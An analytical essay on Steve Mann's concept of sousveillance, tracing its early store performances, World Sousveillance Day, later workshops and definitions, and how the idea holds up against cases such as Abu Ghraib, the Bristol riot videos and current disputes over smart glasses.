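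The visit therefore isn't a clean test of the 2003 findings, because shopping for a friend is an obvious reason to take pictures, and a clerk hoping to sell a necklace has good reason to allow it. But the jewelers' calm is hard to reconcile with the claim that such stores object the most, and the errand does not explain why nobody reacted to the photograph of the sign. Although one afternoon doesn't refute the paper, it shows that an obvious camera could go unchallenged in a Toronto mall without any talk of bosses or malfunctions. The number of 2001 visits that drew no objection would therefore have been worth reporting.

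Guards at Rockefeller Center in New York were less relaxed. According to Reason, they once warned the Surveillance Camera Players that they could watch the group everywhere it went.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the five performances with proper counts. The closest thing to a repeat in another country may be the "Sousveillance Tour of Seattle", listed in the program of the Seattle conference, CFP2005 (2005). The program doesn't record how store staff responded. The organizers also gave out bags with surveillance domes on them. Mann (2009) recalls 500 bags, some with wireless cameras and some with only a flashing red light, and says people liked them. But these were people at a conference on privacy and computers, and store guards with a rule to enforce might react differently.

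Two incidents tested the "cannot" excuse when Mann had more at stake. In *More on "A Cyborg Unplugged"*, Vernon relates a newspaper account of Mann's attempt to board a plane at St. John's, Newfoundland. The three-day ordeal included a strip-search, some bodily injury and the loss of equipment worth $56,800.

The other incident was at a McDonald's in Paris on July 1, 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyborg' allegedly attacked over camera implants* gives Mann's version, in which one employee accepted a doctor's note about his eyewear and let him order. During the same visit, the note failed to satisfy another employee, who angrily tried to pull the device off his head, although it would not come off without tools. Scientific American's *Professor Offers Proof that McDonald's Tried to Take His Google-Style Glasses* reports that McDonald's disputed his account. The company told the Associated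 Press (2012) that its workers had feared he was recording people in violation of their privacy.

Researchers have since tested a related idea, that people tolerate a wearable camera more readily when the wearer needs it. Goodman, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility*, summarize a large survey about Google Glass, a computer worn like eyeglasses. Respondents found it more acceptable when the wearer had dark glasses and a white cane, and when they learned that it was helping with transit directions rather than email.

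For *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) had 40 sighted people walk along a corridor past blind participants whose smart glasses described whoever was approaching. On a scale from −3 to +3, the sighted participants' average agreement that blind people could use such a device in public was 2.4, compared with 0.6 for use by anyone. An online survey with 180 analyzed responses gave averages of 2.2 and 1.0, respectively.

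These results are consistent with the "cannot" end of the scale, but needing a camera is different from being unable to turn it off. The results also come from a questionnaire, and the participants didn't have to decide whether to throw someone out of a store.

The online survey also complicates the 2003 paper's finding that more obvious equipment made an encounter with staff more likely. Lee and colleagues showed some people a blind person wearing a conspicuous GoPro camera and others a blind person wearing smart glasses. In the GoPro group, 87 percent said the camera was easy to notice, against 16 percent in the smart glasses group. Yet the people who saw the smart glasses were slightly more uncomfortable with the idea of being recorded. Guards can respond to a camera they notice, but people may be more bothered by a hidden one once they know about it. *Black Mirror?*, a study of AI-powered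 lifelogging cameras, draws on later research to suggest that a device's visibility and uncertainty about what it can do still affect how people respond to smart glasses (*Black Mirror?*, 2026).

Not everyone is more accepting of such a camera when its user needs it, even among people who might use one themselves. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) draws on interviews with 16 people with visual impairments about other people's cameras. Twelve were more tolerant when the person with the camera had a disability. The other four said it would not affect their attitude, and one said, "I don't see what difference it makes."

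## How the idea spread and how it held up

Few people could build the equipment used in the 2001 performances, but anyone with a camera, even a broken one, could take part in World Sousveillance Day, Mann's call to photograph surveillance systems on Christmas Eve.

### World Sousveillance Day

The event predates its name. Hettinga (1998), in *ShootBack this Thursday (answers to questions)*, forwarded a message in which Mann called December 24, 1998 "National Accountability Day" or "National ShootBack Day". Mann wrote that people could join in as a protest, or could agree with the stores that cameras are good and help by bringing more. He said Christmas Eve was ideal because the shops would be packed and customers stuck in line could pass the time taking pictures.

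Accounts of the event's first year differ. Ronald Deibert, another organizer, told Hrab that 2002 was the fourth year, which points to 1999 if the event was annual. *Smile, You're On Camera*, a short Reason item about the day, mentions earlier attempts in 1998 and 1999 but none in 2000, and Mann's message also supports 1998 as the first year. Deibert may still have counted correctly, because if the organizers skipped 2000, the 2002 event was the fourth, though only the second called World Sousveillance Day.

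Deibert taught at the University of Toronto and directed its Citizen Lab, which studied how individuals could use technology to promote democracy and human rights. He wanted the day to draw attention to every form of surveillance, not just cameras, and hoped it would start a debate about the anti-terrorism laws that governments had passed after September 11, many of which he thought were badly drafted. In *Record the Surveillance Cams*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, GruffGoat linked to a Wired article about the event and credited Deibert with the idea. The 1998 message makes Mann a more likely source, although Mann himself credited an international coalition.

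Mann kept revising the announcement. In the July 2001 text that McCullagh circulated, one reason for choosing December 24 was that fewer police officers would be available. Mann had removed that line by December, perhaps because it was less funny after September 11. In 2001 he told participants to bring disguises against face-recognition cameras. The next version, which McCullagh (2002) circulated in *World Sousveillance Day*, drops the disguises, keeps the jokes about "shooting sprees", and explains sousveillance as "accountability from below".

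Nobody seems to know how many people took part. Mann promised that anyone who photographed a store's cameras would soon attract guards, which he called "a universal phenomenon" in large organizations. No guards came during Hrab's visit to the Eaton Centre. The day probably did more to popularize the term "sousveillance" than the practice.

### Toronto in 2004 and Seattle in 2005

Mann, Nolan and S. Martin then organized an academic workshop, the International Workshop on Inverse Surveillance, at a Toronto hotel on April 12, 2004. The call for participation, which Ito (2004) posted as *International Workshop on Inverse Surveillance*, covered camera phones, electric eyeglasses and wearable "black box" recorders. It also suggested that the subject of a photograph might own it, and that children might record bullies and abusive teachers. The program committee included Stephanie Perrin, a former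 director of privacy policy at Canada's industry department, and Jim Gemmell, who worked on MyLifeBits, a Microsoft project to store a person's whole life as data.

The organizers planned for 25 people at the meeting, which took place within three years of the word "sousveillance" appearing in print. Mann later reported that 30 attended and others took part remotely. They met in three small rooms, one for each track: the philosophy of sousveillance, its business opportunities, and "existemology", Mann's word for what people learn by choosing and building their own ways of perceiving.

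The Seattle tour took place exactly one year after the workshop, at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference. CFP2005 lists it after a day-long session on vanishing anonymity, where Mann spoke about sousveillance. In another Slashdot post, *Sousveillance in Seattle*, Eh-Wire wrote that Mann led a group of attendees on a "surveillance camera hunt" that confounded the guards at a downtown mall.

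Slashdot readers argued about the tour in hundreds of comments. One reader thought a store manager had been consistent in objecting to handheld cameras but not to the domes on the conference bags, because the manager was worried about customers' comfort and customers would hardly notice the domes. This fits the 2003 finding that obvious equipment makes a confrontation more likely. It is also slightly troubling, since some of the domes contained cameras and the customers were comfortable only because they didn't know.

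Another reader complained that the tour made life harder for service workers who "consider their days blessed" if nothing happens. A third replied that guards can think for themselves and that somebody might persuade them to ignore a silly rule. Others thought government cameras would have been a better target than a private mall's. A supporter pointed out that protesters' own videos had helped to get charges dismissed after the 2004 Republican convention in New York, which is a good argument for recording the police but has little to do with photographing a shop's ceiling.

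The conference opened with a debate on whether sousveillance was the only weapon individuals had or whether "more cameras" were "just adding to the problem". Many digital privacy campaigners evidently thought the latter. Newitz wrote that they hated Mann, as they hated surveillance cameras, because he recorded everything, and that he "embodies the very problem he wants to solve".

### Personal sousveillance and equiveillance

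By then Mann had changed the definition so that recording everything counted as sousveillance. In his 2004 paper, he called the original idea *hierarchical sousveillance*, as when citizens photograph the police. He added *personal sousveillance*, which meant recording one's own experience with a camera at eye level, whoever was in front of it. The first definition in his glossary is "the recording of an activity by a participant in the activity". In 2009 Mann called this the "formal legal definition", but he cited no law.

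The wider meaning suited Mann's own life, since he wore his camera among friends as well as guards. It also connected his work to products that companies were developing, such as Nokia's planned "life 'blog" and Hewlett-Packard's "Casual Capture". It included shop staff too. Mann imagined a shopkeeper recording a day at work to share with friends, which would put the shopkeeper and the customer on the same side.

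The word lost much of its connection to power. In 2003, Mann, Nolan and Wellman defined coveillance, watching between equals, as "neither" surveillance nor sousveillance. A year later, Mann's glossary made it a part of sousveillance. Under the broader definition, a parent who films a baby's first steps practices sousveillance. Read literally, the definition also covers a police officer who takes part in an arrest while wearing a body camera, even if the police department controls the recording. George Holliday, who videotaped the beating of Rodney King but took no part in it, practiced sousveillance only in the older, hierarchical sense.

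Mann also proposed *equiveillance*, a balance between surveillance and sousveillance. He contrasted the two in a table that he presented as a result of the Toronto discussions, though an earlier version of the workshop's call already contained most of it. According to the table, authorities usually keep surveillance recordings secret, while people often publish what they record themselves. Mann expected sousveillance to correct its own abuses, because a violation of privacy would usually be obvious at once and the victim could talk to the person behind the camera.

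Equiveillance, a balance between surveillance and sousveillance, needs a unit of measurement, and Mann never found a convincing one. In 2009 he compared it to the scales of justice, with surveillance in one pan and sousveillance in the other. Paul Reilly's *Sousveillance* (2020), an entry in an encyclopedia of citizen media, describes Mann's later model, the "Veillance Plane", which puts the two on perpendicular axes so that both can increase together. In Mann's example, a tavern installs three more surveillance cameras, and six customers with wearable cameras offset them for a while.

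The tavern's six customers would not have as much power as its owner even if they had twice as many cameras. The owner can ask them to leave, but they can't ask the owner to take down the cameras. The owner's cameras also keep recording after the customers go home.

### Abu Ghraib and the importance of an audience

Vian Bakir used both of Mann's categories in a 2010 book on the media and political communication. One of the book's cases was the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. In Reilly's summary, Bakir found a personal impulse in the "trophy shots" that guards took as mementos, and a hierarchical one in how the pictures became public. A whistleblower gave two CDs of them to army investigators in January 2004, and CBS News and other outlets published them about three months later. Bakir argued that the photographs fueled the insurgency by exposing a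 covert policy of torture, although the US government presented the abuse as an isolated incident.

The wider definition suits this case because its personal category helps explain why the pictures existed. The case fits less well with the idea of watching from below, because the guards had almost total power over the people they photographed and took some of the pictures to enjoy that power. The photographs became a check on authority only when somebody gave them to a different audience.

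Mann and Joseph Ferenbok also emphasized the audience in a 2013 article in *Surveillance & Society*. According to Reilly, they argued that sousveillance's effect may depend on the size of the network that distributes it, though smaller groups can still start a conversation about unequal power. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the hope that carrying a camera will make guards behave well. It also implies that whoever runs the network has a great deal of influence.

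### Would universal watching help?

Near the end of their 2003 paper, Mann and colleagues call total surveillance and sousveillance "an ultimate act of acquiescence" and warn that the combination may only serve "the existing dominant power structure". They reason that universal watching would make monitoring available everywhere and collect data on everything. People who already have power would presumably be best placed to use it.

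The paper then quotes the novelist William Gibson, from a documentary about Mann called *Cyberman*. If everyone watched the surveillance, Gibson says, it "would be neutralized. It would be unnecessary." Mann and his co-authors introduce the remark with "Or as", as though Gibson were making the same point, but he predicts nearly the opposite. They then say that what matters is whether people become aware of how surveillance disempowers them, not how much watching there is. That answer fits reflectionism well but is hard to reconcile with equiveillance, which Mann proposed a year later and which is all about the amount of watching.

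Mann's own projects give some support to the pessimistic view. In November 2001 he invited participants in World Sousveillance Day to enter their pictures in a competition, and the message that McCullagh forwarded said the pictures would go into "a national face recognition database". This may have been a reflectionist joke, but if anyone had built the database, the authorities could have used it just as well as the public.

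Camera phones made the question practical, and Mann (2007) welcomed them in *Cyber Glogger*, an artist's statement, as the "all-seeing eyes" of an inverse panopticon. Reilly is less optimistic in an encyclopedia entry, pointing out that people who post videos of the police on Facebook or YouTube also give those companies personal data, and that the companies' algorithms affect who sees the videos. Posting a video can therefore embarrass the police while giving the companies more information about the person who filmed it. Gibson's "neutralized" doesn't describe this well, because the two kinds of watching reinforce each other instead of canceling out.

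### The Bristol videos

Even when people watch a video, it may not persuade them. In *Every little helps?*, Reilly (2015) examined how YouTube users responded to footage from Stokes Croft, a district of Bristol, England. Violence broke out there on April 21, 2011, after police raided a squat. News coverage linked the riot to a campaign against a new Tesco supermarket, but residents blamed heavy-handed policing, and YouTube videos seemed to support them. In one, an officer shoves a man out of the way without warning.

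Reilly sorted and interpreted a sample of viewers' comments on these videos by theme. He found that YouTube gave people a place to see and express alternative views of the riot, but that many commenters still seemed to follow the news media's account. In his later entry, he wrote more bluntly that most commenters did not regard the videos as evidence of police brutality. Many criticized the crowd, and commenters often criticized officers for being too gentle.

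This is a real problem for the mirror theory, because many viewers focused on the crowd even though the camera was pointed at the police. But people who comment on YouTube are not a cross-section of the public, and comments written after the event can't show what they believed before they watched. The video could also be useful to the man the officer shoved if he makes a complaint, even if it doesn't persuade strangers online.

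Footage had more effect in some other cases. Reilly cites research by Deen Freelon and colleagues on Black Lives Matter, which spread footage of police killings. They found that Twitter debates led some conservatives to acknowledge for the first time that the killings were unjust. One widely shared video showed a New York officer holding Eric Garner in a chokehold while Garner repeated that he couldn't breathe, but a grand jury declined to indict the officer. In 2020, a teenager's video of George Floyd's death contradicted the Minneapolis police department's first statement, which had described a "medical incident", and helped prosecutors convict an officer of murder. Reilly concludes that such footage works best as part of a wider campaign that reaches social and traditional media. Garner's case suggests that even such a campaign may not be enough.

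### Smart glasses

Mann and his coauthors expected most people not to mind when another ordinary person recorded them. Mann described a similar experience in 2004, writing that hostility from peers had largely disappeared by the 1990s, while hostility from organizations had grown. Guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario had pushed him out of the building, and the chief curator later told him the reason was possible copyright infringement. Mann's laboratory responded by building a recorder into every seeing aid it made.

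Much of the earlier hostility from peers had been about how his equipment looked. Anders Hove, an editor of MIT's student newspaper, wrote that Mann's web camera went "too far", but Mann noted that Hove's first complaint was about its strange appearance, not privacy. Mann expected such reactions to fade as the equipment became small enough to fit into ordinary clothing and eyewear.

The equipment did shrink, and people now object because they can't see it. CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026), an interview with Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, describes the dispute over smart glasses as it stood in November. French prosecutors are investigating online videos of women who did not know they were being filmed. In Germany, the organization HateAid has filed a complaint against Meta, which has about 76 percent of the world market. Australia's attorney-general has ordered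 an inquiry by the privacy commissioner, and several city councils there have banned the glasses from places such as public pools and playgrounds.

Meta says its products have privacy protections built in. Sulston replies that owners can easily disable the lights that show when some devices are recording. Sulston is a campaigner, and an investigation does not prove guilt, but the number of official responses suggests that the objections go beyond a few activists.

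All of this is consistent with the 2003 expectation as it was worded. People in Performance One could see both the camera and the picture, and in Performance Two a bright projector revealed the hidden camera. Smart glasses give strangers neither warning. The complaints do count against Mann's later claim that sousveillance tends to correct its own abuses, since people can't confront a wearer if they don't know about the recording. The claim was doubtful even in 2004, because the same paper describes eyeglasses with a camera hidden so well that close inspection would not reveal it.

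The dispute also exposes a gap in the idea of coveillance, because Mann's categories never took account of inequality between strangers. A man who secretly films a woman at a swimming pool has no official authority over her, so by rank they are equals. Yet Sulston says the victims are overwhelmingly women, children and gender-diverse people. Mann had noticed a similar imbalance in shops, and by 2009 he had made a garment with a camera to film men as they looked at the woman wearing it. But he treated this as a reply to male security guards.

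Sulston counts workers among the people at risk, because pranksters and abusive customers can secretly record them. Mann's performers were also customers who secretly recorded workers, though with better motives. Sulston would ban the glasses from workplaces, protests, hospitals, schools and pools. People could still use phones there, which a guard or police officer can see. But a guard who sees a phone may choose his words more carefully, and Mann hid his camera when he asked shop staff about their ceiling domes.
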